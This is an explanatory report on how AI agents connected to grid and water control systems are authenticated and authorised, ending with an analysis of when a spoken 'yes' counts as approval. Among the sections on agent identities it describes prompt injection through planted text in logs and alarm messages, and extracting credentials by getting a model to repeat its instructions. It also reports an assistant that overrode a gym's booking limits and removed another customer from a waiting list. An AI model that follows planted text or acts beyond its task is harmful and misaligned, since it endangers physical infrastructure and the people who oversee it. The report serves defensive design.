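# Access and authorisation for AI systems connected to critical infrastructure, and the force of a spoken yes

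## Control systems and the AI being connected to them

Operational technology (OT) consists of the computers and networks that monitor and move physical equipment such as breakers, pumps and valves. Power grids, waterworks, pipelines and railways run on it. In recent years laboratories, grid operators and software vendors have begun to connect these systems to large language models, which read and produce ordinary language and can also call other programs. Most of the connections only read data. A few can move equipment, and at least one accepts spoken orders. Access and authorisation are the rules and mechanisms that determine who or what may give such an order, and what evidence the equipment's owner requires before the order takes effect.

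### From the sensor to the breaker

On a power line, a sensor measures the current and sends the value to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer close to the equipment. The controller compares the value with a target, called the set point, and operates an actuator, in this case a breaker. In a waterworks, the actuator would be a valve or a pump motor. The loop runs automatically, in cycles that last from milliseconds to minutes.

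A supervisory system, usually called SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), sits above the controllers. It collects readings from many sites over cable, radio or satellite, in some installations every few seconds, and sends back new set points. The operator watches the readings on a screen, the human-machine interface, and can use it to send an order through the supervisory server and the controller to the breaker. Such an order is a control action, meaning a request that changes the state of a physical process or of the device that governs it. A request for the current reading on line 4 is not a control action, because it changes nothing.

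Safety functions, such as emergency shutdowns, are automatic protections that bring a process to a safe state and take no commands from the operator's screen. They have their own sensors, logic and actuators, and they trigger when a measured value crosses a threshold. Engineers traditionally kept these systems physically and logically separate from ordinary control so that a failure in one would not disable the other, though some newer designs let the two exchange data or combine them in one device. A safety function limits the damage a bad order can do, but it responds to pressure, temperature or current and does not check whether anyone authorised the order. A breaker that opens by mistake may cut power to a district without triggering any safety function, because every protected value stays within its limits.

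Office computing puts the confidentiality and integrity of data first. For OT, the *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), puts human safety first and ranks integrity and availability above confidentiality. Availability ranks so high because the physical process runs continuously. Electricity generation has to match demand from moment to moment, so owners can't reboot a substation controller whenever an update is released; they plan outages days or weeks ahead. They also keep equipment for 10 to 15 years or longer, and many older devices lack encryption, error logs or even passwords, which is one reason control protocols often have weak authentication.

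The ranking constrains every added safeguard. A login that times out during a fault, for example, is itself a hazard. NIST wants strict control over access to OT, but not control that hinders an operator responding to an emergency, and it rejects any security measure that impairs safety.

A wrong command matters more in a control system than in an office because it has physical effects, and a flooded pumping station cannot be restored from a backup the way a corrupted spreadsheet can. The effects can also spread to other infrastructure. NIST describes a case in which a grid loses the microwave link that carries its SCADA traffic. Without monitoring and control, a large generating unit goes offline and a transmission substation loses power. The resulting imbalance leads to a blackout, and refineries, water treatment works and pipelines that need electricity may fail in turn. A mistaken switching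 order at a bad moment could start a similar sequence.

### Who may give the order

A badge reader on an office door illustrates the difference between authentication and authorisation. The reader passes the badge's data to a controller, which checks that the badge is genuine and identifies its owner. This is authentication, which establishes who or what is making a request. The system then looks up whether the owner may enter this room. This is authorisation, which decides whether that person or system may take a particular action. An employee who presents a valid badge at a room she isn't allowed to enter passes authentication but fails authorisation.

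Security engineers group evidence of identity into kinds called factors: something a person knows, such as a PIN; something they hold, such as a badge; or a bodily characteristic, such as a fingerprint or a voice. A door that requires a badge and a PIN uses two factors, but one that requires a PIN and a password uses only one, since both are things a person knows.

The principal is the person or organisation on whose authority an action happens. At the door, the principal makes the request in person. With an AI agent, a language-model system that can call tools, including ones that issue control actions, the software sends the command, but the principal is the operator on shift or the utility that employs her. A controller can authenticate the software correctly without receiving any evidence that the principal wanted a breaker to open.

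### Three degrees of connection

How an AI system can affect a plant depends on how directly its output reaches the actuators. Some systems advise a person by reading data and reporting what they find. Others prepare a complete action for a person to carry out through the ordinary control system. The rest act through tool calls that change the state of the equipment.

The main official guidance is the voluntary *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies. It divides AI into only two categories. Passive AI makes recommendations that go through the plant's normal change process, while active AI influences control directly. The agencies advise owners to limit active control without a human in the loop, since problems can escalate before operators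 notice them. They also write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

Nearly all AI systems in use at grid operators today are advisory. In *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, Wilden (2026) reports that utilities use AI to forecast demand and prioritise maintenance, and that outputs nobody can audit are limiting wider use. One expert told her that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read and done, or why.

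GridCompanion, an assistant from the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB-AST, is a clear example of an AI that only advises. VDE dialog's *Grid operations* (2026) describes it as running entirely on the grid operator's own hardware and connecting to existing applications in read-only mode. It may analyse faults, evaluate load flows and help with documentation, but it may not intervene in the grid. Some operators are already trying it in their operational environments. Because the read-only connection enforces the limit, it holds however badly the model behaves. A faulty answer can still mislead a person into doing the wrong thing, but it cannot operate a breaker directly.

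The California grid operator CAISO has gone further in using AI daily, but has not given it more authority. Khuhro's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* describes agents, in production by 2026, that review requests to take generators and lines out of service. Each night they process more than 500 next-day requests in under eight minutes, and human reviewers make the final decisions. These figures come from a vendor, since Khuhro is a senior vice president at OATI, which built the system with CAISO.

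eGridGPT is a project of the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory, since renamed the National Laboratory of the Rockies. It also advises, but what it offers is closer to an order. In the workflow that Choi, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *eGridGPT*, lay out, the operator asks a question and the software combines it with live SCADA data. It then tries out candidate actions on a digital twin, a simulation model of the real grid. It discards those that would do harm, such as cutting a critical transmission line, and shows the operator the rest. The operator decides. Choi and colleagues give two reasons for this arrangement: the software cannot implement its own suggestions, and it is not legally accountable for them. Much of this was still a plan in 2024. The one result they reported was clerical, matching equipment names between two models of the same grid in about a minute instead of several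 weeks. By June 2026 Choi (2026), in *Control Room of the Future*, was presenting an alarm dashboard that runs on a local model, and among the hurdles he listed was that utilities will not put such systems in the cloud.

An AI system's advice can be so exact that an operator only has to carry it out. In *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-4o received readings from a reactor test rig over OPC UA, a common standard through which industrial devices publish values and accept new ones. It correlated 31 measurements and correctly traced a power output of zero to a fully inserted control rod, where an operator might have suspected broken equipment. It then recommended a procedure in steps of 5 per cent, with a 30-second hold after each.

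Utilities order power shutoffs in extreme weather, when live lines might start wildfires. *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid* (2026) describes a language model that helps operators prepare their response. It reads a structured account of the situation and proposes which further lines to open. It writes its proposals in a restricted grammar so that conventional software can check whether each one is feasible. The model is intended for operators who have the usual grid-analysis tools.

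The boundary between preparing and acting is easy to cross without noticing. Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026), in *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*, built a control-room assistant on a digital twin of the Greek transmission network. The model can only choose tools from a fixed list. If a tool would have side effects, such as changing the state of the system or sending a notification, a separate layer of ordinary software blocks it until the operator approves that specific action. In 1,416 test runs with four models, no such action went through without approval. When the researchers removed the layer, the same model executed the action in all 45 runs that should have required approval.

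The restraint came entirely from the layer rather than the model. An assistant of this design also carries out the action itself once the operator approves, so the operator only has to decide. If she had to open the breaker herself, she would have to find it on the screen, select it and give the command, and each step would be evidence that she meant to open it. With an approval gate, the evidence is whatever the system accepts as approval.

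Some research systems act without approval. Köhle, Anicic and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing*, gave language-model agents direct command of a simulated factory with six modules around a conveyor belt. The two best of three agent arrangements solved 93 per cent of the production tasks on average. The third, in which one agent coordinates the others, found a way around a jammed stretch of conveyor in all ten attempts, although nobody had programmed it to handle faults. A filter hides from each agent any operation that is physically impossible at that moment, such as inspecting a workpiece that has not arrived, but it does not check whether anyone authorised the operation. The agents send their commands over OPC UA, and Köhle and colleagues point out that real hardware with the same interface could replace the simulation.

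*Voice Assistants in Grid Control Rooms* (Chatterjee, 2025) argues that grid operators should be able to use voice assistants to get information and execute commands. Chatterjee is vice president of operations at the US grid operator MISO and chairs the committee on system operation at CIGRE, an international association of power engineers. Her opening example is a spoken question about tomorrow's peak demand, which an assistant could answer without being able to act on the grid, but it would need that ability to execute commands. She asks for robust authentication and warns that a misread command could create operational risks, especially when several operators are speaking at once. In January 2025, she knew of no voice assistant on sale with grid software, and MISO's own pilot was limited to a chatbot that defines terms.

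### From sound to action

A spoken sentence can control a factory machine through a language model. *Beyond touch-based human-machine interface* (Hofmann, Piechulek and colleagues, 2025), from the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg, describes a system designed to let workers talk to machines instead of tapping through menus. The model has three tools. One reads a variable on the controller, one overwrites it with a new value, and one adjusts it by an amount or a percentage, so the model doesn't have to do the arithmetic. The model's standing instructions list each machine's variables and the network addresses and any login details needed to reach them. Nobody trained the model for this task, and the method should work on any machine that supports OPC UA.

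Hofmann and colleagues first tested the design with typed commands. They connected it to a Siemens controller with four variables (a motor speed, a temperature and two text fields) and gave each of five models the same 50 commands, each changing one to four variables. A command counted as correct only if every variable ended up right. GPT-5 mini scored 98 per cent, GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano 96 per cent each, and two models with downloadable weights 90 per cent each.

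That leaves 15 failures in 250 attempts, and the kind of error matters more than the number. The most common error was a lost minus sign. When told to reduce the motor speed by 10, GPT-5 raised it by 10. In three cases a model carried out a command twice, so an increase of 20 became 40. GPT-5 nano took "drop motorspeed 5" as an order to set the speed to 5. Unlike the near misses that a typing error produces, these errors make the machine take a definite action, sometimes the opposite of what the operator asked. Newer models would probably make fewer of them.

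In one of the 15 cases counted as errors, GPT-5 mini asked the user to confirm its reading of a command. The scoring rules treated any question to the user as a failure. That makes sense for a test of how well models call tools, but anyone choosing a model for a substation would want to count such a question as a success.

The researchers then moved the design to a working machine, a robot arm that sprays a polymer coating onto bundles of cable, and added speech. A command now passes through five stages:

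1. A microphone records the worker's sentence, for instance "Start the process, but with 20% higher speed."
2. A speech-to-text model, Whisper, turns the recording into written words.
3. A language model, from the Qwen3 family, receives the words together with its instructions and a list of the functions it may call.
4. It produces two tool calls. One raises the application speed by 20 per cent, and the other puts the text "Apply Coating" into a variable reserved for actions.
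5. Ordinary program code carries out both calls by writing the values to the controller over OPC UA. The controller recognises the text as the name of a work sequence and passes a job number to the robot, which starts.

Meanwhile the language model writes a reply, and a synthetic voice tells the worker that the speed has increased and the process has started. Because the action is already under way, the worker cannot use the reply to catch a misunderstanding before the system acts on it.

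Hofmann and colleagues publish no accuracy figures for this spoken version, and they did not test speech recognition. The 90 to 98 per cent accuracy therefore applies to typed text, and any mishearing would add further errors. They mention that a builder could add safety levels or human approvals.

Each stage passes on less information than the one before. The recording in the first stage includes the speaker's voice and tone and the other conversations in the room. The transcript contains only words, the tool call contains a function name and some values, and the controller receives a new value from a program with a valid login. No stage in the published design establishes who spoke, or to whom. This is usually obvious on a coating machine with one worker beside it, but less obvious in a control room, which is busier and where operators spend part of the shift on the telephone.

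Suppose a grid operator has installed a voice assistant built on the same five stages, with one addition: it asks before it acts. It announces that line 4 is overloaded and asks, "Shall I open breaker 12?" The operator on duty says "yes" in answer to a colleague on the phone, and the breaker opens. The microphone picked up a word she spoke, and the transcript was correct. The language model matched the "yes" to the only question it had open, the tool call named the right breaker, and the controller accepted a properly formed command from software authorised to send it.

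## How people and AI agents are given access

The controller that opened breaker 12 could not check whether the operator wanted it open, and many controllers do not check the sender's login either. A utility therefore decides in advance who may send commands, by creating an account, giving it a role and opening a path through the network. Utilities developed these arrangements for employees and contractors, and anyone who connects an AI agent has to work within them.

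### From the login to the pump

Suppose an engineer working from home has to raise a set point at a pumping station. The water company has given her a named account that nobody else uses, so the company can trace her actions and close the account when she leaves. The account's role determines what she may do. She can read the values at every station and change set points at the twelve she maintains, but she can't rewrite a controller's program. This follows the principle of least privilege, which is that an account gets only the access its tasks require.

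Her laptop has no direct connection to the pump. The company has divided its network into zones, groups of equipment with a common function, and the firewalls between them pass only traffic the company has listed in advance. A buffer called the demilitarised zone (DMZ) separates the office network from OT. It contains a jump host, a specially secured computer that is the only entrance for remote sessions. The engineer logs in to the jump host with a password and a second factor and opens the control software there. That software is allowed to connect to the supervisory server, which passes her new set point to the controller.

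Zero trust is the practice of assuming that an intruder is already inside and checking each request for access by identity, context and risk. It comes from office computing. *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology*, published on 29 April 2026 by CISA and four other US departments and agencies, warns that owners can't transfer it wholesale to equipment that is decades old and runs continuously. The paper strongly recommends a jump host for older networks. This is a workable compromise because the jump host authenticates users on behalf of devices that cannot do so themselves.

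Some control rooms let operators share a privileged account. Older equipment may support only one, and sharing keeps a console from locking during a change of shift. The login then shows that somebody in the control room acted, but not who. CISA accepts shared accounts in existing systems if the owner compensates for them, for instance with physical controls, procedures for departing employees and a vault that stores the passwords and changes them regularly. It also notes that physical access is a common second factor in OT, so the lock on the control room door can be part of the authentication.

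Equipment vendors need access too, often from another country and only for a few hours. Many owners open the connection only for a specified maintenance window, an arrangement called just-in-time access. At an industry event in December 2026, Walid Dimachkie of the security company Appgate advised owners to assume that a contractor's device is already compromised (MeriTalk, *Experts Urge Feds to Adapt Zero Trust to Protect Critical Infrastructure*). He would route every vendor session through an intermediary that records the session, can end it immediately, and enters the password without showing it to the contractor.

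Owners also have to keep office and control-network accounts separate. Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that US agencies link to the Chinese state, has copied login data from the central directories of office networks. If the control network uses the same directory, a password stolen from the office network works there too. CISA therefore advises owners not to connect the two account systems.

The international standard series IEC 62443 turns these practices into requirements. Under Part 3-2, owners divide a plant into zones connected by controlled paths called conduits. The 2013 edition of Part 3-3 grades its requirements by four security levels. At the first level, a system must identify and authenticate its human users. The second adds a unique identity for each person and authentication for devices and software processes, which would include an AI agent. From the third level up, people who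 log in from an untrusted network need multi-factor authentication.

Similar rules are mandatory for the more important control systems of the North American grid. CIP-004-7, the reliability organisation NERC's standard on people's access, requires a utility to grant access according to need, check every quarter that everyone with access has an authorisation on file, and remove a dismissed employee's remote access within 24 hours. CIP-005-7, NERC's standard on the network's boundary, requires an electronic perimeter that blocks all traffic the utility has not expressly permitted and justified. Remote users must connect through an intermediate system with encryption and multi-factor login, and the utility must be able to detect and cut off a vendor's active session.

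NERC's glossary defines interactive remote access as access by a person and excludes communication between systems. The multi-factor rule for remote logins may therefore not cover an AI agent that opens its own session, although the perimeter rules do.

### Why the perimeter carries so much weight

Modbus dates from 1979 and is still common in industry. A Modbus request to open a valve contains the device number, a code for the operation, the address of the value to change and the new value. It has no field for a user name, password or signature, so a controller carries out the request whether it came from the supervisory server or from a contractor's laptop on the same network. Messages in basic DNP3, which many electricity and water utilities use, include the sender's address, but nothing in the message proves that the address is genuine. With either protocol, a controller accepts a command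 largely because of where on the network it comes from.

According to CISA, most OT networks operate without authentication or encryption. Secure versions of both protocols exist, but owners often leave the security features off because this makes equipment easier to combine and keeps older devices working. CISA generally considers signatures more urgent than encryption. A signature lets the receiver check who sent a message and whether anyone has altered it, while the message stays readable, so an expired certificate need not halt the plant. If a device supports neither signatures nor encryption, the owner can put a gateway in front of it that checks the sender and passes the command on in the old protocol.

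In a plant without such additions, the engineer's identity goes no further than the supervisory server. Beyond it, her set point change looks like any other message on the network, and the controller can't apply the limits of her role because it never receives them. The plant has to rely on its zones to restrict access, and they need upkeep. Someone can carry malware into an isolated network on a USB stick, or write a firewall rule that lets too much through. An intruder can then use the plant's own engineering tools and appear to be a normal user.

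Some owners restrict access further by setting read and write permissions for individual data points in a controller. For example, a program may be allowed to read a pump's pressure and speed but change only its speed. Where the equipment supports them, these permissions limit what a person can change by mistake, and they would limit an AI agent in the same way.

### Exposed controllers in 2023 and 2026

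In November 2023, attackers took over a controller at the water utility in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, one of the targets of a hacking campaign (CPO Magazine). CISA (2023) and its partners attributed the campaign to CyberAv3ngers, a group affiliated with Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The group targeted programmable logic controllers made by the Israeli company Unitronics, many of which were reachable from the internet and still had the factory password.

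The attackers compromised at least 75 devices in the United States, according to the later count in the FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026). On these devices, they replaced the program that runs the equipment with their own, and investigators were still finding the malicious code in 2026.

The FBI and six other US agencies issued that advisory in April 2026 in response to a similar campaign, and expanded it in July. Since at least March, a group affiliated with Iran had been disrupting controllers at water, energy and local government sites. The attackers used the manufacturers' own programming software, running on rented servers, to connect to badly configured controllers over the internet. At first the agencies knew of attacks on Rockwell Automation controllers. By July they had added Schneider Electric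 and Siemens, and suspected the attackers were trying whatever they could reach. Some victims had their operations interrupted and lost money.

The attackers' changes were more dangerous than a simple shutdown. At one site, the FBI found an altered program that kept the plant's ordinary functions but overrode the instructions that held it within safe limits. Other changes disabled shutdown and alarm logic, so equipment could become unsafe without any warning to the operators. The attackers also falsified data on operators' screens. An operator who checks such a screen before approving an action will approve it on false information, even if the utility has carefully verified her identity.

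The agencies first recommend taking controllers off the open internet and putting them behind a secure gateway and firewall. For Rockwell controllers, they also recommend turning the physical switch on the device to its "run" position, which prevents anyone from replacing the program remotely. The switch has to be turned by hand, so neither a remote attacker nor an AI agent can change it.

Attacks on water systems continued through the summer. At the December event, Mischa Beckett, who directs threat intelligence at the contractor GDIT, spoke about attacks across the Midwest that she said were attributed to Iran. MeriTalk reports no details of how the attackers got in.

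In the 2023 and 2026 campaigns, the basic weakness was that a stranger could reach the controller. The victims may well have had named accounts and sensible roles on their supervisory servers, but these made no difference because the attackers' commands did not pass through those servers. A hurried AI project could recreate this weakness by giving a cloud-based assistant its own connection to a controller.

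### Connecting an agent without opening a new path

To address this risk, the December 2025 guidance on AI in OT from CISA, ASD's ACSC (the Australian government's cyber security centre) and their partners recommends that the control network push data out to the AI system, so that the AI system needs no permanent access inward. Owners can enforce this with equipment that physically transmits in only one direction. Any new connection should pass through the existing DMZ or jump host, and the AI should appear in the records under its own identity, distinct from those of people and ordinary machines.

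The arrangement works well for an assistant that only advises. GridCompanion, for example, needs nothing more because it reads a grid operator's data and cannot intervene. Language models typically run on a company's business network and work with exported data, and the agencies' recommendations fit that use. An assistant that opens breakers is harder to fit in because its commands have to travel inward. The agencies offer fewer specifics for that case. Besides keeping a human in the loop, they want owners to test the AI like any other new OT system and make sure the plant can fall back on conventional automation or manual operation.

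*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, 2026), from the cyber security agencies of Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, is stricter. It advises organisations to use AI agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to critical systems. Taken literally, this rules out letting an agent open a breaker on a transmission line. But the document also includes controls for high-impact actions, such as prior human approval and credentials issued only when needed. It covers AI agents in IT generally, which may explain why it does not settle whether an agent in a control room could take such actions.

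A utility could satisfy both sets of guidance reasonably well by letting the agent propose switching actions without giving it standing permission, which is authority granted in advance for a class of actions. The agent would receive permission to carry out each action only after a person had approved it. Its own work would then stay close to the low-risk category, and the operator would still make the decision about the breaker.

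The newest of the official documents is *Hardening Department of War Critical Operational Technology Environments with Zero Trust Principles*, which the US National Security Agency (NSA) published on 8 October 2026, according to its publications list. According to MeriTalk's *NSA Issues Zero Trust Guidance for Defense Operational Technology*, the NSA wrote it mainly for national security systems, military networks and defence contractors, but also recommends it to those who protect civilian infrastructure. The announcement set no deadline for implementing it.

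The NSA asks owners to verify users, devices, workflows and communications continuously. ExecutiveGov reports that the agency gives two reasons related to AI: organisations are building AI into operational technology, which creates new points of attack, and adversaries are using AI to automate reconnaissance and develop exploits faster. The second reason also favours credentials that expire sooner. Letting a password stay valid for a year was already risky when a person had to try a stolen one on each system in turn, and software can now do that in minutes.

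### A borrowed account or its own

The easiest way to give an agent access is to run it under its user's account, because nobody has to create a separate account or work out which permissions the agent needs. Li (2026) observes in *Trusted Credentials, Untrusted Behavior* that this is common practice at supercomputing centres, where the agent acts with its user's credentials and inherits the user's access to files and computing time.

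Letting an AI assistant use an operator's account would be risky in a control room. Suppose the operator on shift may switch 300 breakers, and she asks the assistant to summarise the alarms on line 4. The assistant can operate all 300 breakers while it writes the summary, and every command it sends appears under her name. If it starts to misbehave, the quickest way to stop it is to block the account, which also locks her out when she most needs to act.

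The alternative is an identity that belongs to the agent. ASD's ACSC and its partners ask developers to give each agent its own cryptographic keys or certificates, and owners to keep a register of approved agents and refuse access to any that are not on it. An agent's permission should cover only the equipment, operations and period that its task requires. For line 4, the process could work as follows:

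1. The operator asks the assistant to take line 4 out of service, which requires opening breaker 12.
2. Ordinary software outside the language model, called a policy service, checks the identity of the agent and the role of the operator. Once it has the required approval, it issues a credential that allows the agent to read the measurements on line 4 and open breaker 12 within the next ten minutes.
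3. The agent sends its command, with the credential, to a gateway in front of the controllers.
4. The gateway checks that the credential is genuine, still valid and applicable to this operation on this breaker. It then passes the command on in DNP3, or whatever protocol the controller uses.
5. The credential expires when the job is finished or the ten minutes are over. A supervisor can revoke it sooner without touching the operator's account.

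The credential has to identify both the agent and the operator on whose authority it acts, and it should allow only actions that both are permitted to take. Otherwise, a person could use the agent to get around limits on their own access. The five countries' guidance gives the example of a calendar assistant that can see everybody's meetings when it needs only those of the user who asked. The equivalent in a utility is an assistant that can operate every substation and takes requests from a trainee who is not permitted to operate any.

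The gateway must check each command, since a check at the start of the session soon goes out of date. ASD's ACSC describes a customer service agent that keeps relying on permissions it received at start-up. After an attacker compromises a component it uses, the agent can still call sensitive account functions because nothing checks those permissions again. Conditions on a grid can change even without an attacker. For example, permission to energise a line becomes dangerous if a repair crew starts work on the line an hour later.

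The model should also not have access to secrets. In the factory system that Hofmann and colleagues built, the model's standing instructions include any login details needed to reach the machines. Anyone who can get the model to repeat its instructions could obtain those details. Dimachkie's advice for contractors solves the same problem for agents by having an intermediary insert the credential after the model has produced its request, so the model never sees it.

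Systems with several agents need the same discipline whenever one agent delegates to another. An agent may create others to do parts of a job, and if each passes on its full authority, the owner soon loses track of who can do what. The five countries' agencies want every delegation to have an expiry time and a record of who granted it, and want agents prevented from changing their own permissions. They also suggest separate roles for agents that coordinate, read and act. In a plant, only agents that act would hold credentials for control actions, so a fault in an agent that reads alarms could not move equipment directly.

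These access controls can fail, and in OT a refused command may be as harmful as a wrong one. CISA wants just-in-time access only where it does not endanger the plant, and warns that slow approvals tempt staff to set up unofficial workarounds. A gateway that depends on a remote identity service stops working when the connection is lost. Justin Chin of Ping Identity, another speaker at the December event, recommended registering contractors locally in advance so that they keep their access when a site is cut off. He would also run a new gateway in monitoring mode first and tighten its rules gradually. This is a sensible way to find rules that would block legitimate work, but the gateway does not block anything in monitoring mode, so the agent should not be able to send control actions until blocking is turned on.

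### The confused deputy

An agent with its own narrow permission can do less damage than one with a borrowed account, but no one can tell from the permission why the agent used it. The underlying difficulty is what computer scientists call the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it.

In one example from ASD's ACSC, a company has an agent that installs security updates and can write to any file on the company's computers. An employee outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply an update and clear the firewall's logs. The employee isn't allowed to delete the logs, but the agent is, and it deletes them. In another example, an attacker who has compromised a minor tool gets a purchasing agent to change contracts and approve payments. Because a trusted agent carried out each step, the records look legitimate and the company takes longer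 to notice the attack.

Someone who is not a user of the system can also misdirect the agent. A control-room agent reads alarm messages, maintenance notes and suppliers' documents, any of which can contain an instruction. The language model receives that instruction as text, along with the operator's request, and may act on it. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection.

Li considers a researcher who belongs to two supercomputing projects, A and B, and asks an agent to find out why a job in project A failed. If someone has planted instructions in the job's log, the agent may follow them and read project B's data or start an unrelated job. The researcher is entitled to do both, so this requires no stolen password or breach of permissions, and the operating system and job scheduler record normal activity by an authorised user. Li calls an agent in this state a hijacked authorised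 agent. Telling the agent to ignore logs would not solve the problem, because it needs the evidence in the log to diagnose the failure.

The agent has overstepped its task, but ordinary access controls record only what an account may do. The researcher's request exists only in her conversation with the agent. Li compares existing controls at computing centres with what an investigator would need to recognise a hijacked agent. The table applies that comparison to a control room.

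| Control | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Login and multi-factor authentication | Which person or agent opened the session | Whether a command came from the operator's request or from text the agent read |
| Roles and permissions | Which equipment the account may operate | Whether that equipment has anything to do with the current task |
| Network zones | That the command came by a permitted path | Whether something redirected the agent within a permitted session |
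| Record of the agent's actions | Which commands the agent sent | Whether the agent was following the operator or the text |

Li's position paper reports no attack rates, and TaskBound, the benchmark that would measure them, was still in development in July 2026. A utility therefore cannot use the paper to estimate how often planted text will mislead an agent. The argument about access controls does not depend on that rate, however. Even if a better model resisted nearly every attempt, the login and permissions would look no different when one succeeded.

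An agent can also exceed its task without any planted text. In August 2026, ASD (2026), the parent agency of the Australian centre, highlighted a case that ABC News had reported. A user asked an AI assistant to book gym classes. The assistant altered bookings to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not explicitly approved this, and the assistant could not undo it.

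Two of the capabilities Li proposes would help in a control room. The first is to limit an agent's authority to its task. An agent summarising alarms would have no permission to operate any breaker, so no text in an alarm message could make it open one. The second is to label each piece of text with its source when it enters the model's context, so that software can treat the operator's words differently from a supplier's manual.

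Limiting authority to the task works best when someone can define the task in advance. Li leaves open how users should do that for exploratory work, which includes diagnosing a fault on a grid, because the operator may not know at the start which lines or substations are involved. If the permission is narrow, the agent will have to interrupt her with requests for more access, but a broad permission restores much of the original risk. Some risk remains even when the permission fits the task exactly. An agent that has to relieve an overload on line 4 needs authority over breaker 12, and a misleading message could still cause it to open the breaker at the wrong time.

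ASD's ACSC and its partners therefore require a person's approval before actions with serious effects. They add that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, must decide which actions need approval. An approval can provide evidence from outside the agent that a person wants this action now, which the credentials don't provide. Even with its own identity, a ten-minute permission and a connection through the jump host, the assistant that asked about breaker 12 would have had only the operator's "yes" as evidence that she wanted the breaker open, and she had said that to a colleague on the phone.

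## When a spoken yes is a command

The assistant mistook the operator's "yes" for permission. The mistake is easy to make, because people use the same word to give orders, give permission, supply facts and show that they are listening. Grid operators and air traffic controllers have long had rules for telling these uses apart. Philosophy of language helps explain what those rules must establish.

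### Four uses of one word

In *How to Do Things with Words* (1962), the philosopher J. L. Austin pointed out that some sentences carry out an act instead of describing one. Saying "I name this ship" at a launch names the ship, but only if there is an accepted procedure and the speaker is the right person to follow it. Austin imagined walking up to a ship, smashing the bottle and announcing a name. The ship would remain unnamed because nobody had chosen him to name it. The audience also matters. A warning, for example, succeeds only if the hearers understand it as a warning, a condition Austin called uptake.

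The American philosopher John Searle developed the theory in *Speech Acts* (1969) and later papers, where he sorted speech acts by purpose. An assertive commits the speaker to something being true, while a directive is the speaker's attempt to get the hearer to do something. An order is a directive that requires the speaker to have authority over the hearer.

In a control room, the operator gives a command when she decides on an action and tells someone to carry it out. She consents, or approves, when someone else proposes the action and she lets it go ahead. If the assistant asks whether breaker 12 feeds the hospital and she says "yes", she has only confirmed a fact, and her answer doesn't authorise anyone to open anything. When a colleague is explaining a fault, her occasional "yes" means only that she can hear him.

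Searle classed both orders and permission as directives, and the breaker opens whether the operator orders it or says yes when the system asks. But an order is stronger evidence of what she wanted. She must have thought of breaker 12 to say "open breaker 12", but she can say yes after only hearing a question, which she may have misheard.

### Where a yes gets its content

The meaning of a spoken "yes" depends on the question it answers. After "Shall I open breaker 12?" it is a command to open the breaker, while after "Is line 4 still overloaded?" it is a report about the line. A recording of the word alone is therefore no evidence that anyone approved a switching action. Interpreting the answer also requires knowing what question the operator heard, which may differ from the one the system asked.

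Suppose the assistant asks, "Do you mind if I open the breaker?" Taken literally, "yes" is a refusal, because it means the operator minds. But people also use this question to ask for permission, and many would answer "yes, go ahead". Searle called this an indirect speech act, because the speaker performs one act by way of another, here requesting permission by asking whether the operator minds. A bare "yes" could answer the literal question or grant the request. Software that treats every "yes" as consent would open the breaker even when the operator meant to object.

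A "yes" to a negative question is ambiguous. If the assistant asks, "You don't want breaker 12 open?", an English speaker who answers "yes" may mean "yes, I do want it open" or "yes, that's right, I don't". In Japanese and several other languages, the usual word for "yes" confirms the negative statement, so an operator who grew up speaking one of them may well mean the second.

The assistant could also ask two questions at once: "Has the crew left line 4, and shall I open breaker 12?" The operator may know that the crew has left but still be thinking about the breaker. Her "yes" would then answer only the first question, and the software would have no way to detect that.

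A designer can avoid all three problems by having the assistant ask one positive question at a time and name the action in it. "Shall I open breaker 12?" meets that standard, but the breaker still opened by mistake. The colleague on the phone had also asked a question, so two questions were awaiting an answer, and the assistant had information about only one of them.

People usually notice such confusions because they check that others have understood them. Herbert Clark and Edward Schaefer, psychologists who studied recorded conversations, described how in *Contributing to Discourse* (1989). One person presents something, and the other gives evidence of having understood it. The two go on until both believe they have understood each other well enough for their current purpose. Clark and Schaefer ranked the evidence roughly from weak to strong:

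1. The listener keeps paying attention.
2. The listener makes a relevant next move, such as answering the question.
3. The listener acknowledges what was said, with a nod or "uh-huh".
4. The listener demonstrates understanding, for instance by paraphrasing.
5. The listener repeats all or part of it word for word.

A bare "yes" to the assistant belongs near the weak end, because it would fit almost any other question equally well. The standard of "well enough for their current purpose" also varies with the action. A "yes" is enough when the assistant offers to read out a forecast, but it makes sense to want a repetition for an action that cuts off a district.

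### Six premises

The step from "the operator said yes" to "the operator authorised the action" looks like one inference, but it depends on six premises:

1. An authorised person spoke.
2. She was addressing the system.
3. She was answering this proposal, and she understood it as the system meant it.
4. She meant her answer as a go-ahead.
5. What the system carries out is what it proposed.
6. Nothing relevant has changed since she answered.

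In the breaker 12 case, the operator who spoke was on shift and authorised to open the breaker. The assistant had no evidence of this, and a trainee's "yes" would have worked just as well. A voice check would help less than it seems, because such checks sometimes match the wrong person.

The argument fails because she was not addressing the system. She was therefore not answering its proposal, which she may not even have heard. Whether she meant her "yes" as a go-ahead depends on what her colleague had asked on the phone. If he had asked whether he could send a crew to another substation, she gave a go-ahead only for that. If he had asked whether she was still on the line, she gave no go-ahead at all.

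Within seconds, the assistant opened the breaker it had named in its question, so probably nothing relevant had changed. An engineer who tested only whether it opened that breaker would have found no fault.

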